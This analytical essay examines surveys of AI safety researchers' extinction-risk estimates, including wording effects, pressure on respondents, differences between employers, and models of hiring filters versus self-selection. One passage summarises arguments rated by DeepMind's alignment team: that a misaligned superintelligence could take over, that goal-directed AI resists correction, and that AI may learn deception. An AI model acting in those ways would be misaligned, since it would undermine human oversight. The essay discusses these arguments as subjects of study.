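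The clearest case is the 2021 respondent who answered 50% on misalignment but thought that a narrower reading would give about 15%. The respondent's reasoning was that humanity may need advanced AI to get close to the best possible future, and that such AI will get us there only if it broadly does what we want. On a broad reading, a world that never builds advanced AI therefore counts towards the 50%, because its AI systems fail to deliver what people wanted, though only by being too weak. That is a long way from what most people mean by misaligned AI. Other comments in *Existential risk from AI survey results* describe similar shifts:

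| Question | Answer given | Answer on another reading | What changes | Distance in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misalignment | 50% | 15% | Leaves out worlds whose AI is merely too weak | 1.7 |
| Misalignment | 96% | 85% | Leaves out disasters caused by deployers who did not care what happened | 1.4 |
| Neglect | 15% | 30% | Counts safety research done while building AGI, as well as before | 0.9 |
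| Misalignment | 56% | 38% | Takes "what the people deploying them wanted" literally, even where their wishes are bad for the world | 0.7 |

In two of the four rows, a respondent stops counting as a pessimist without changing any belief about AI. The largest shift, 1.7 units, is more than three-quarters of the 2.2 units between the optimist and pessimist cutoffs. These respondents pointed out the ambiguity, but others may have settled on one reading without mentioning it.

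One commenter, surprised by how far apart the answers were, suggested asking people for both the estimate their own reasoning leads to and the estimate they would act on after giving weight to what other informed people think. The commenter expected the second set to be closer together. Bensinger's questions did not specify which estimate to give, so some of the spread may be because some people reported their own view and others had already averaged it with their colleagues' views.

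The format of the answer can matter even more than the question. AI Impacts cites an experiment in which Karger and colleagues (2023) asked some people to answer in the form "1 in X", after showing them examples of rare events such as death by lightning (1 in 300,000). These people gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the experiment, wrote in a comment on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that the effect was probably weaker among experts than among the members of the public who showed it, because most experts already had considered views. AI Impacts also notes that researchers have seen the effect only once. But a much weaker effect would still matter here, since even a tenfold one would turn an answer of 10% into 1%.

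### Pressure on the answers

At five of the six organisations in the 2021 survey, respondents received the form from a colleague. Different answers might embarrass different employers. At a company that builds advanced AI, an answer of 70% implies that the company's own work is dangerous, while at a charity that raises money to prevent a catastrophe, an answer of 2% casts doubt on the need for the charity. Employees with either view had to trust that no manager would learn their answer.

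Respondents had some protection, because Bensinger removed their names before publishing the answers. But Bensinger, a known pessimist at MIRI, had still received the names, and the published chart marked each answer by employer and type of work. In a small team, colleagues might have been able to guess from this who had written what. Some of the 17 respondents who left out their employer may have done so to avoid being identified, and their higher answers would fit with pessimists being more cautious about this. The 17 may also have included people who had recently left OpenAI and had no new employer to name.

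People in the field have described pressure to give lower numbers. One commenter on the 2021 results recalled feeling uneasy filling in the 2020 survey, because their honest answer to some questions was 65% and they expected respected colleagues to say 10%. They answered honestly anyway, but in conversation they had twice caught themselves giving unusually low chances that transformative AI would arrive soon, to people who might be put off by high ones. Bensinger argued that someone who calls a risk unlikely but worth worrying about sounds like a sober scientist, while someone who calls it likely sounds like a crank, and that pessimists may also keep quiet for fear of causing a panic.

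Some pressures also push estimates upward. Bensinger warned that respondents might have been swayed by knowing the surveyor's own high estimate, or by a forum argument about AI risk then under way. A commenter who had worked on AI admitted to an incentive as well, since higher estimates made that work seem more important.

If pressure mainly led people to give lower estimates, anonymous surveys should produce higher estimates than public statements do. One commenter compared Bensinger's 2021 results with about 15 earlier estimates and found that they ranked around fourth highest, which fits that prediction. But three earlier anonymous surveys, including the 2020 one, had produced notably lower figures, and the commenter remained puzzled.

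The pressure may push people in different directions. If staff at a pessimistic organisation raise their estimates and staff at an optimistic one lower theirs, each workplace will look more uniform than it is, and the gap between the two will look wider. An outsider could easily mistake that pattern for selective hiring.

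## Differences within one employer and between employers

When a survey pools the staff of many organisations, answers may vary widely because colleagues at the same employer disagree, or because each employer has a settled view that differs from the views elsewhere. Applicants would notice the difference, because a field where each employer's staff think alike can contain every opinion and still offer most people only one or two places where they would fit in. Inferring from the spread that safety employers welcome varied views means assuming that colleagues disagree, which a pooled range of 5% to 95% can't confirm.

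### Nine researchers at three employers

Suppose that nine researchers work for three employers, three at each. Three of the nine put the risk at 5%, three at 20% and three at 80%. They could be sorted by opinion or mixed evenly:

| Arrangement | Employer A | Employer B | Employer C | Variance within employers | Variance between employers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorted | 5, 5, 5 | 20, 20, 20 | 80, 80, 80 | 0 | 1,050 |
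| Mixed | 5, 20, 80 | 5, 20, 80 | 5, 20, 80 | 1,050 | 0 |

A survey of all nine gives the same results either way: a mean of 35%, a median of 20%, a range of 5% to 80% and a variance of 1,050. The last two columns come from a standard identity:

total variance = average variance within employers + variance of the employers' averages

Larger employers get more weight in both the within-employer and between-employer terms. In the sorted field, colleagues all give the same estimate, so all the variance comes from the gaps between the employers' averages of 5%, 20% and 80%. In the mixed field, every employer averages 35%, so all the variance is among colleagues.

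The sorted field could result from three strict hiring filters, each letting in a different kind of person, or from people applying where they expect to find agreement, without any filter. A strict filter at any of the three employers would be much less likely to produce the mixed field. The spread within employers is therefore the relevant evidence about their openness, and measuring it requires knowing where each respondent works.

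Random error mostly ends up in the within-employer part, so it can make a uniform team look divided.

### The 2021 answers by employer

Bensinger's 2021 survey appears to be the only one whose published answers can be matched to employers. *Existential risk from AI survey results* links to an anonymised spreadsheet, in which 27 of the 44 respondents gave an affiliation. Sorting their answers to the misalignment question produces this table:

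| Employer | Answers | Lowest | Median | Mean | Highest | Optimists | Pessimists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 10 | 10% | 15% | 27% | 56% | 3 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 6 | 2% | 26% | 21% | 30% | 2 | 0 |
| MIRI | 5 | 66% | 70% | 80% | 98% | 0 | 5 |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 6% | 43% | 35% | 50% | 1 | 2 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 2 | 15% | 39% | 39% | 63% | 0 | 1 |
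| None named | 16 | 3% | 35% | 45% | 95% | 3 | 7 |

(The last row leaves out the respondent who gave a range.)

All five MIRI respondents gave higher estimates than anyone who named another employer. The lowest estimate at MIRI was 66%, and the highest among people who named another employer was 63%. If employers had nothing to do with the answers, the chance of MIRI's five being the five highest of the 27 would be about 1 in 80,000. People had expected a gap, and one person who forecast the results in advance guessed a mean of about 50% at MIRI and 10% elsewhere. The actual means were 80% and 28%.

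For the 27 people who named an employer, 61% of the variance lies between employers and 39% within them. Without MIRI, the share between employers falls to 11%. That is about what chance alone would produce, since randomly shuffling the other 22 people among the four remaining employers would give an average of 14%. The shares between employers are similar in log-odds, at 55% with MIRI and 9% without. Bensinger, judging by eye from the chart, thought employers differed a fair amount even without MIRI. These results don't support that for this question, but with so few people, a moderate difference could easily go undetected.

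In 2021, staff views on AI risk appeared to be similar within MIRI and fairly mixed within each of the other four employers. The mix at those four weakly supports the view that they are open to differing opinions. A hiring filter could explain MIRI's figures, but so could self-selection or the influence of colleagues, equally well. Of the 17 MIRI staff who received the survey, 12 either did not answer it or did not name MIRI in their response.

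Of the eight researchers in Bensinger's forecast group who put the risk from neglected safety research at 10% or less, four worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, three at OpenAI and one at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. None worked at MIRI, but we can't tell from their answers whether MIRI would have hired an optimist.

A team's members can disagree a good deal even if none of them is an optimist. Estimates from MIRI's researchers ranged from 66% to 98%, a spread of 3.2 units of log-odds, while those from OpenAI's ranged from 2% to 30%, a spread of 3.0 units. It would therefore have taken about as much evidence to bring MIRI's researchers together as OpenAI's. Someone at 8% would still have been far from every one of the MIRI researchers.

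Some of the disagreement within the four mixed employers may come from the wording of the question. Two of the Future of Humanity Institute's three pessimists would have fallen below 50% on another reading of it. The institute would then have had three optimists and one pessimist, who was exactly at the cutoff. Noise could matter even more. In the four-week retest described earlier, which covered other topics, 39% of the variance was unstable. The same share here would be as large as all the variance within employers. Colleagues may therefore have disagreed much less than the table suggests.

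Respondents at different employers also tended to do different kinds of work. All five MIRI respondents did technical safety research, whereas three of the four at Open Philanthropy described themselves as governance or strategy researchers and the fourth as neither. Two to ten people per employer are too few to separate the effect of the workplace from that of the job.

### Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team

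No respondent in 2021 named DeepMind. The most detailed evidence about its safety staff comes from 2022, when eight members of its alignment team rated Yudkowsky's list of 43 arguments for expecting advanced AI to end in ruin. They used a scale from "agree" through "unclear" to "disagree". Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist on the team, published the ratings and the members' unsigned comments that August as *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*.

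Krakovna's summary listed nine arguments that drew the most agreement:

- Human-level ability is not a ceiling for AI.
- A superintelligence with the wrong goals could easily take over.
- An AI's abilities will extend to tasks that nobody wanted it to perform.
- Some problems will first appear only in dangerous situations.
- Training an AI towards a goal does not ensure that it adopts that goal.
- Nobody has a reliable measure of whether an AI's output is aligned.
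- A system that reasons about how to bring about outcomes does not naturally accept correction.
- A powerful AI will search through options that people cannot foresee.
- Human weaknesses make AI hard to contain.

The team mostly rejected four other arguments, which concern what people can do about the danger, though an outsider might take anyone who accepted all nine for a pessimist. One of the four was that somebody must use AI for a "pivotal act", a drastic step that stops everyone else from building a dangerous system. The members thought the period of acute danger had to end somehow, but they didn't like the prospect of a small group ending it in one move. They also mostly rejected the claims that safety researchers confuse two incompatible approaches to alignment, that nobody can teach others to spot lethal problems, and that the lack of a plan is a sign that humanity will not survive.

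Sixteen arguments divided the team most. The comments on four of them give an idea of the disagreements:

| Yudkowsky's argument | A member who agreed or mostly agreed | A member who disagreed or mostly disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building only weak or narrow AI will not save us | It would not end the period of danger | Narrow AI could help people cooperate |
| Nobody knows how to give an AI particular inner properties, or check for them | Current tools for looking inside models are inadequate | Better tools could solve this |
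| AI will think in utterly alien concepts | True of highly intelligent AI | AI will probably learn many of the natural concepts that people use |
| Too few people have noticed or understood the risks | Especially true of understanding | Anyone with a lower p(doom) more or less has to disagree |

The last comment is one of the few signs in the exercise of how high a member's risk estimate might be, and it suggests that at least one of the eight had an estimate well below Yudkowsky's.

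The sixteen controversial arguments reflect fewer than sixteen separate disagreements, because some answers depended on others. One member agreed that narrow AI was insufficient on the assumption that the world could not cooperate to avoid building AGI. In another comment, a member accepted that saving the world would mean running an AI capable of killing everyone, but only if narrow AI was insufficient. One disagreement about international cooperation could therefore produce several splits. Krakovna named cooperation as a crux, along with whether capabilities will grow smoothly and whether AI will become useful for alignment research before it becomes good at deception.

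The published ratings don't show how far the eight members differed in their risk estimates. Krakovna sorted each row of the tables from agreement to disagreement, so a column does not follow one person through the list. Four members might have accepted nearly every controversial argument while the other four rejected nearly all of them, which would suggest very different estimates. The same tables could also result if each member rejected a different handful, in which case all eight could have had the same estimate. Members also often accepted a statement but doubted that it made catastrophe much more likely, and Krakovna concluded that it would have been better to collect separate scores for the statement and its implications.

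The eight were a subset of the team, and Krakovna warned that they did not speak for DeepMind or for its other safety researchers. About a year later, she wrote that the overall distribution of agreement "probably still holds", or had perhaps moved somewhat towards disagreement with Yudkowsky, but she had not repeated the exercise and said she did not really know. She had hoped that other groups would try it. A few people asked for the template, but as far as she could tell, none of them completed the exercise.

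The exercise is still good evidence that people on one safety team could disagree about central arguments and put their disagreements in writing, though anonymously. That counts against the idea that the team required its members to accept a standard set of doctrines. It is weaker evidence that the team included optimists, because eight people who all put the risk at 30% could have written the same disagreements.

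In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, Krakovna puts the chance of AI causing extinction over the next 15 years at around 10%. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, gave no figure in an interview with Robert Wiblin, but rejected the view that AI systems will probably end up with catastrophically wrong goals unless people make a massive effort to prevent it. Wiblin says most people working on AI safety hold that view. Shah considers such an outcome plausible enough to justify a lot of work, but sees "no particularly compelling argument" that it happens by default. A team whose head holds this opinion seems unlikely to require applicants to hold the opposite one, though some interviewers may be less relaxed than Shah.

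### Public statements in autumn 2026

Staff at AI companies began to talk about extinction much more openly in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Hubinger gave the estimate of more than 10% within a decade in a public reply to Coxon, and added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The warning was about future systems. Hubinger regards current risks as low, according to *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026).

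Nanda's estimate of at least 10% came later that month, in a video for a project by Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit. The Jerusalem Post describes the project as an attempt by people worried about AI to share their concerns directly with the public. Nanda works at Google DeepMind, so the two statements cover two of the largest safety employers, but one statement from each may not represent opinion there.

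Public statements by a lab's researchers can't serve as a representative sample of its staff, because the people who spoke chose to do so. Consider a safety team of 100, of whom 60 put the risk at 2% and 40 put it at 20%. If one of the 60 and four of the 40 speak in public, four of the five estimates the public hears are 20%, even though most of the team puts the risk at 2%. This can happen without anyone silencing the optimists. A person who thinks the danger is small has less to warn about, and might reasonably see no point in responding to a colleague's resignation letter with a 2% estimate.

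The press then selects again. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) gathered posts by nine researchers and executives under a headline about experts warning that AI could soon kill us all. A researcher who had replied that Coxon was exaggerating would not have been included. Even so, one of the nine, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, said he did not know what probability to put on literal extinction, though he called the pace of AI progress "frankly terrifying". Researchers can be alarmed without giving a high estimate, and any list of p(doom) figures would leave out someone like Wolfe, who gave no figure.

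Some of the posts described colleagues' views as well as the writer's own. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called the fear "a common sentiment amongst my peers". People tend to know best the colleagues who share their concerns, so such remarks may describe the writer's friends more accurately than the workforce. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) includes two other remarks about differences that a survey could test. Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that more senior employees were more concerned, and Coxon, who had worked at both companies, thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes better than OpenAI's. If Marks is right, team leaders' statements would overstate the average estimate of the people they lead.

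The recurrence of 10% in these statements is also weak evidence. Axios explains that inside an AI company a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Hubinger's figure covers a decade and Krakovna's covers 15 years, while the report of Nanda's video gives no time limit. Nolan points out that Hubinger's figure is also close to the typical answer of 10% that machine learning researchers gave in AI Impacts' 2022 survey when asked about humanity losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's post alone is therefore not evidence that Anthropic's safety staff are more worried than AI researchers in general.

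A volunteered statement can prove that an employer has at least one person with a given view. Hubinger and Nanda show that someone can publicly put the chance of extinction at 10% or more while working at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A statement from a safety researcher who puts it at 1% would be more informative for the dispute about hiring, but reporters covering the aftermath of Coxon's resignation were not looking for one.

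### Employers with no data

Published risk estimates that identify respondents' employers cover 27 people at five organisations, and all date from May 2021. Only the Future of Humanity Institute, which has since closed, and Open Philanthropy had both an optimist and a pessimist on the misalignment question. On the neglect question, only the Future of Humanity Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI had both, and the center's only two respondents answered 10% and 68%. OpenAI's six answers show real variety below 30%, but the company has changed so much since 2021 that they are a poor guide to its current safety staff.

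The evidence on Google DeepMind consists of the eight sets of ratings and a few individual statements. Bensinger did not survey Anthropic, one of the most important safety employers, so the evidence there is almost entirely what its staff have chosen to say in public. No staff estimates appear to have been collected for METR, Britain's AI Security Institute or the great majority of the roughly 120 organisations in the field.

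Small teams could not easily supply the missing data without revealing who gave which answer. A larger employer could run an anonymous poll and publish only the median and the range of the middle half of the answers. That would be enough to show whether researchers with similar estimates tend to work for the same employer or whether each employer has a mix of views.

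## What a hiring filter would do to the spread

Even complete figures for every employer would describe only the people it hired. Inferring an employer's hiring habits from them requires some idea of how a filter changes a pool of applicants. Only some filters remove the views they disfavour and leave a narrow range, although people usually assume that all filters do. A small model shows why, using hypothetical inputs because nobody has published risk estimates for applicants to safety employers.

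Suppose applicants' estimates, in log-odds, follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The middle applicant puts the risk at about 12%, and half of all applicants fall between 5% and 27%. Optimists make up 45% of this pool and pessimists 9%.

### A cutoff

Under a hard filter, an employer rejects every applicant whose risk estimate is below some cutoff. If it rejected everyone at 10% or less, the standard deviation of its staff's log-odds would fall from 1.5 to about 0.9. Surveys can detect this kind of filter fairly easily, because no staff would give low estimates.

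In the 2021 answers, only 11 of 19 researchers put the risk from neglected safety research above 10%, so the employers as a group can't have hired only people with estimates above 10%, though a single employer such as MIRI could have. Random error might explain one or two of the other eight answers, if people who believed 12% wrote down 9%, but it could explain all eight only if a large share of the staff believed the risk was just above 10%.

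Lower cutoffs are harder to rule out. The footnotes of *Existential risk from AI survey results* show that at least two of the eight answered exactly 10%, and an employer with a 5% cutoff would not have screened them out. The evidence against a 5% cutoff comes from the few lowest answers, such as 1.9%, and random error is most likely to have distorted those.

### A preference that grows with the estimate

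A soft filter makes an offer more likely as the applicant's estimate rises, but turns nobody away automatically. Suppose the chance of an offer doubles with each unit of log-odds. An applicant at 27% (log-odds of −1) then has twice the chance of an equally able applicant at 12% (−2), who has twice the chance of one at 5% (−3).

Multiplying the number of applicants at each estimate by their chance of an offer gives the distribution among staff. An applicant's log-odds are x, the mean is μ, and the standard deviation is σ. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".

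applicants at x ∝ exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²)

chance of an offer at x ∝ exp(kx), where k = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 gives a doubling per unit

staff at x ∝ exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ² + kx)

Completing the square in the last exponent gives −(x − μ − kσ²)² / 2σ² plus a term that does not depend on x. This is the applicants' bell curve moved to the right by kσ², with the same standard deviation, σ = 1.5. Since kσ² is 0.69 × 2.25 = 1.56, the mean rises from −2 to −0.44, which corresponds to an estimate of about 39%.

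Biologists use the same result to describe natural selection. Lynch (2018), in *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features*, derives it for any normally distributed trait, showing that selection moves the mean by the variance multiplied by the slope of the logarithm of success. Hiring differs in that all of the variance counts, not only the inherited part.

| | Applicants | Staff after a hard filter at 10% | Staff after the soft filter |
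| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean log-odds | −2.0 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| The same as a risk estimate | 12% | 28% | 39% |
| Standard deviation of log-odds | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Middle 90% of estimates | 1–61% | 11–71% | 5–88% |
| Optimists | 45% | 0% | 12% |
| Pessimists | 9% | 17% | 38% |

The soft filter moves the average further than the hard one does, but it isn't visible in the spread. It is also severe, since pessimists get offers at about 16 times the rate of optimists. The staff's estimates still range from 5% to 88%, and one person in eight is an optimist, so someone who saw only the staff might reasonably conclude that the employer didn't care what applicants thought about the risk.

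Measured in percentages, the filter even makes the staff look more divided than the applicants, with the standard deviation rising from about 19 percentage points to 27. This happens because the filter shifts the group from the crowded low end of the percentage scale toward the middle, where a unit of log-odds spans more percentage points. The wide spread of percentages in a safety survey is therefore equally compatible with a strong filter against optimists and with no filter, so it is poor evidence for or against one.

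### Where the doubling has to stop

The chance of an offer cannot exceed 100%, so the doubling must stop at some point, which depends on how selective the employer is. MATS, a research fellowship that trains people for AI safety work, made offers to 126 of the 2,203 applicants to its summer 2026 cohort (5.7%), according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* If the employer in the model made offers at that average rate, an applicant with a risk estimate of 50% would have about a 13% chance of an offer, and the chance would reach 100% only at an estimate of about 95%. About one applicant in 2,000 would have an estimate above that.

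The limit is even further away at a fellowship such as Pivotal Research's in London, which accepts about 3% of applicants. Pivotal says similar programmes usually accept 1% to 5%. The limit would matter for an employer that took one applicant in three. The doubling would then have to stop at an estimate of about 53%, and everyone above that would have the same chance of being hired, which would narrow the spread among staff somewhat. Few safety employers are likely to take such a large share of applicants, so the uncapped model is a decent approximation.

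### Filters on something else

The model also covers unintended filters, such as a preference for "mission alignment", because of an equation in Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change*, which applies to selection of any kind:

change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with success ÷ average success

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. The equation has no term for the selector's intent, so hiring for any quality that correlates with high estimates will raise the average estimate.

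Suppose interviewers rate applicants on mission alignment, and the ratings have the same standard deviation as the applicants' log-odds and a correlation of 0.5 with them. If each extra unit of rating doubles the chance of an offer, the average log-odds rises by 0.78, half as much as before. The median estimate rises from 12% to 23%, the share of optimists falls from 45% to 26%, and the standard deviation of the log-odds stays at 1.5.

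Some employers might instead prefer people who agree with them. Suppose an employer is most likely to hire applicants whose estimate is 25%, the median answer in the February 2026 survey, and the chance of being hired falls on either side along a bell curve with a width of 1.5 units. An applicant 1.5 units from 25% is then about 61% as likely to be hired as one at 25%, and an applicant 3 units away is about 14% as likely. This filter does narrow the spread. The standard deviation drops from 1.5 to about 1.1, optimists fall from 45% to 27% of the total, and pessimists fall from 9% to 7% even though the average estimate rises.

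A wide spread of risk estimates within an employer is evidence against a hiring preference for agreement, but not against a preference for people who are worried about AI risk. People can easily confuse the two when they say employers want "aligned" staff.

### A real pool of applicants

The MATS applications can be used to check whether the model gives sensible results for real people. MATS asked applicants for its 2026 cohort to rank AI risks, and staff scored each ranking from 0 to 100 by how well it matched a reference ordering. The score measures opinion but is not a risk estimate, since a person could order the risks exactly as MATS does and think all of them unlikely. MATS has scores for nearly everyone who applied, including those it rejected.

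MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* divides the applicants into fifths by score. In the lowest fifth, 3.8% were on at least one mentor's list of preferred candidates, compared with 15.1% in the highest. The rate roughly doubles with every 27 points of score.

If every applicant had the average score of their fifth, the mean was 68.6 for all applicants and 77.0 for those on a mentor's list, with standard deviations of 18.7 and 17.0. A fourfold difference in success rates therefore raised the average by 8.5 points but narrowed the spread by only about a tenth. The formula kσ² predicts a rise of 8.9 points, which is close, given that these scores stop at 100 and don't follow a bell curve exactly.

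The invented filter is still much stronger than selection at MATS, which moved the average by a little under half a standard deviation. The filter moves it by about one.

Able applicants may know the field better and therefore rank the risks in the expected order, so the fourfold difference does not establish that mentors preferred certain opinions. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* tested this on the 791 applicants for empirical research who had reached the final stage. It measured how often a prediction placed a randomly chosen successful applicant above an unsuccessful one. A composite of skill ratings did so 67.8% of the time, and adding the risk-ranking score raised this by 2.8 percentage points, with a margin of error that included no improvement. The score may have given mentors, or the earlier screens, little information beyond skill. However, the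 test was weak because many low scorers had dropped out before the final stage.

### Self-selection and hiring add up

In the model so far, the applicants' estimates are an input. In reality they result from people's decisions to enter the field and apply, and those decisions may favour the worried just as a filter does. Let the chance that someone applies be proportional to exp(ax), and the chance that an applicant gets an offer be proportional to exp(bx). The number a is the strength of self-selection and b the strength of the hiring filter. Multiplying the two gives

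exp(ax) × exp(bx) = exp((a + b)x)

The staff's average is therefore the wider population's average plus (a + b)σ². Staff data can't be used to estimate a and b separately. The table gives four invented histories that start from the same wider population, whose middle estimate is 5%, and end with identical staff.

| Each unit of log-odds multiplies the chance of applying by | It multiplies an applicant's chance of an offer by | Middle applicant | Middle staff member |
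| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.12 | 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 1.56 | 2 | 12% | 39% |
| 1 | 3.12 | 5% | 39% |
| 4 | 0.78 | 53% | 39% |

Self-selection accounts for the whole difference between staff and the wider population in the first row, where employers are neutral, while employers account for all of it in the third. In the last row, employers lean towards optimists even though the staff are far more worried than the wider population. A survey of staff would give the same results in all four cases, including a standard deviation of 1.5, and surveying more staff would only measure the same average more precisely. Even the sum a + b can't be estimated without agreeing on which wider population to compare staff with, and it isn't obvious whether that should be all AI researchers, all computer scientists, or everyone who could do the work with some training.

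Ecologists have the same problem when they map a species from chance sightings. The number of records from a place depends on how many plants or animals live there and on how likely people are to record them. *Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models* (Fithian, Elith and colleagues, 2014), a study of eucalypts in south-eastern Australia, points out that the data would be the same if there were twice as many trees and each were half as likely to be recorded. It estimates that a tree near Sydney was about 10,000 times as likely to be recorded as one in some rugged inland areas.

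The worst case for an ecologist is a variable that affects both where animals live and where people report them. *Finite-sample equivalence in statistical models for presence-only data* (2012) gives the example of koalas and roads. If people mostly report koalas near roads, ecologists cannot tell from the reports whether koalas avoid roads. Risk estimates pose the same problem in hiring, since they may affect both who applies and whom employers choose.

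The two effects merge because both are pure exponentials. If the curve for the chance of an offer instead levels off as it approaches 1, the effects can in principle be separated. *Using Temporal Replication and Partial Pooling to Improve Practical Identifiability* (Mottier, Lang and colleagues, 2026) proves that under simple conditions this difference in shape is enough to separate the number of animals from the chance of recording them. But when the chance is low, the capped curve almost coincides with the exponential. At MATS's offer rate the two curves differ by about 6%, too little for a few dozen survey answers to reveal.

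Mottier and colleagues also ran simulations in which different variables drove the two steps, which is an easier problem than the one in hiring. The overall levels of abundance and recording were still hard to estimate. Using five years of data instead of one helped a lot if they assumed that the chance of recording was similar from year to year. Without that assumption, some estimates were off by more than 100%. Repeated hiring rounds might help similarly, but only if something other than the risk estimate also varied between them.

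Data unaffected by one of the two steps helps most. For eucalypts, this data comes from planned surveys, in which ecologists visit chosen sites and note whether a species is there. Fithian and colleagues found that a small amount of this data can do a lot to correct a large set of chance records. For hiring, the equivalent is a sample of applicants taken before any employer has chosen among them.

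### When applicants expect the filter

The sum a + b treats self-selection and hiring as separate, but people decide whether to apply partly by guessing how an employer will treat them. *The Gatekeeper Effect* (Koren, 2023) analyses this as a game. A candidate with a rough idea of their own fit chooses whether to apply. A gatekeeper, who also has imperfect information, then decides whether to let the candidate take a test that requires their time and effort. When two candidates compete, the one about whom the gatekeeper has less accurate information is more reluctant to apply.

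Koren's gatekeeper is worse at judging one candidate and doesn't dislike anyone's opinions, so the result carries over only by analogy, but the incentive is similar. Suppose a job is worth applying for when the chance of an offer is at least 3%, and most applicants have a chance of 4%. A filter that halves optimists' chances leaves most of them at 2%, so they don't apply, and the number of optimists on the staff falls by more than half. Those who still apply have unusually strong records and may get offers as often as anyone else.

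An employer in that position could accurately report equal success rates for optimists and others. The filter's effect would appear in a, where it would look like self-selection. Comparing applicants' offer rates can therefore miss a filter that people know about before they apply.

The effort of applying also affects who applies. In Koren's game, the candidate faces the effort of the test only after getting past the gatekeeper, so an easy first stage encourages candidates who doubt their chances to try. Pivotal Research has shortened its main form to under an hour for most people and tells readers not to let the low acceptance rate decide whether they apply. Optimists who expect a poor reception should be more willing to apply there than to an employer that begins with an unpaid work test of several days.

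### Eight optimists among 19

We can use the share of optimists among staff in the 2021 survey to reason about hiring. Let s be the share of optimists among applicants, and let r be an optimist's chance of an offer divided by that of anyone else, including people with middling estimates. If r is 1, employers made offers to both groups at the same rate.

According to Frank's basic equation, a group's share after selection is its share before multiplied by its success rate relative to the average. Dividing the optimists' share by everyone else's removes the average:

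optimists on staff ÷ others on staff = r × s ÷ (1 − s)

With eight optimists and 11 others, this becomes

r = (8/11) × (1 − s)/s

The formula's result depends on s, which nobody measured. The formula also assumes that both groups were equally likely to leave their jobs and equally likely to answer the survey, and that nobody's risk estimate crossed 10% after they joined.

| Optimists among applicants (s) | Optimists' relative chance of an offer (r) | Range for r allowing for sampling error |
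| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 1.70 | 0.59 to 4.6 |
| 42% | 1.00 | 0.35 to 2.7 |
| 60% | 0.48 | 0.17 to 1.3 |
| 70% | 0.31 | 0.11 to 0.85 |

The same eight people could have been hired by employers that favoured optimists by 70%, by neutral employers, or by employers that gave optimists less than a third of everyone else's chance of being hired. None of the four values of s is absurd. In the 2020 survey of safety and governance researchers, at least half put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% or less. Applicants might be less worried than people already in the field, or more worried if the news has drawn them in.

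The last column allows for the small sample. If the 19 were a random draw from a larger group of researchers, a 95% confidence interval for the optimists' share of that group would run from about 20% to 67%. Eight optimists out of 19 would therefore be clear evidence of a filter only if optimists made up less than a fifth or more than two-thirds of the applicants. The 19 were not a random draw, so the true uncertainty is larger.

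A bigger survey of staff would not solve the problem. With 80 optimists among 190 researchers, the interval would shrink to between 35% and 49%, but the middle column of the table would not change.

If the middle applicant's risk estimate is 12%, the soft filter from earlier in this section produces staff of whom 12% are optimists. A random sample of 19 staff would then include eight or more optimists only about once in a thousand tries. If the middle applicant's estimate is 3%, the same filter produces staff of whom 42% are optimists. In that case, four-fifths of the applicants are optimists, and r is about 0.18. The 2021 answers therefore count against the filter combined with the first group of applicants, but not against the filter on its own.

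### Data that would separate the explanations

The most useful missing number is s, the share of optimists among applicants, and it would be easy to collect. Anonymous answers from about 100 randomly chosen applicants would be enough to estimate it to within 10 percentage points. The employer would have to keep the answers from the people making hiring decisions, and applicants would have to believe this, or they would give the number they thought the employer wanted.

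Linking the answers to offers would measure r directly. If a pool as large as MATS's, with 126 offers, had 42% optimists among its applicants, neutral selectors would make about 53 offers to optimists. Selectors who gave optimists half the chance of other applicants would make them about 34 offers, a difference too large to attribute to chance. If optimists had three-quarters of the chance of other applicants, they would get about 44 offers, which could not be reliably distinguished from neutral selection in a single cohort. An employer that hires five people a year would need decades to detect even the stronger filter, so small organisations would have to pool their records.

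These comparisons would also need some measure of ability. If optimists had weaker research records on average, they would get fewer offers even from an employer that ignored their opinions. If they had stronger records but got offers at the same rate as everyone else, the equal rates would hide a filter against them.

Tracking applicants from one round to the next would help in studying self-selection. In its overview of the 2026 data, MATS (2026) recommends recording returning applicants' earlier results, because people who reapply do better than first-timers and it is unclear how much of the difference comes from real improvement and how much from who chooses to reapply. The same records could show whether optimists give up after a rejection more often than pessimists do. People who considered applying and decided against it would be harder to reach, but only they could say whether the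 reception they expected had put them off.

Existing kinds of data could offer some evidence of a hiring filter. If the risk estimates of researchers at one large employer stopped abruptly at the low end, that would suggest a cutoff. A narrow range on both sides of the employer's average would suggest a preference for agreement. However, self-selection could produce either pattern.

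## Who chooses to enter the field

People have views about AI risk before they apply for a safety job, and those views influence whether they apply. Measuring this self-selection requires knowing the beliefs of people who could have entered the field but didn't. Surveys of AI researchers in general come closest to providing this, but they omit the economists, lawyers and philosophers whom safety employers also hire, and some respondents already work on safety.

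### What other AI researchers believe

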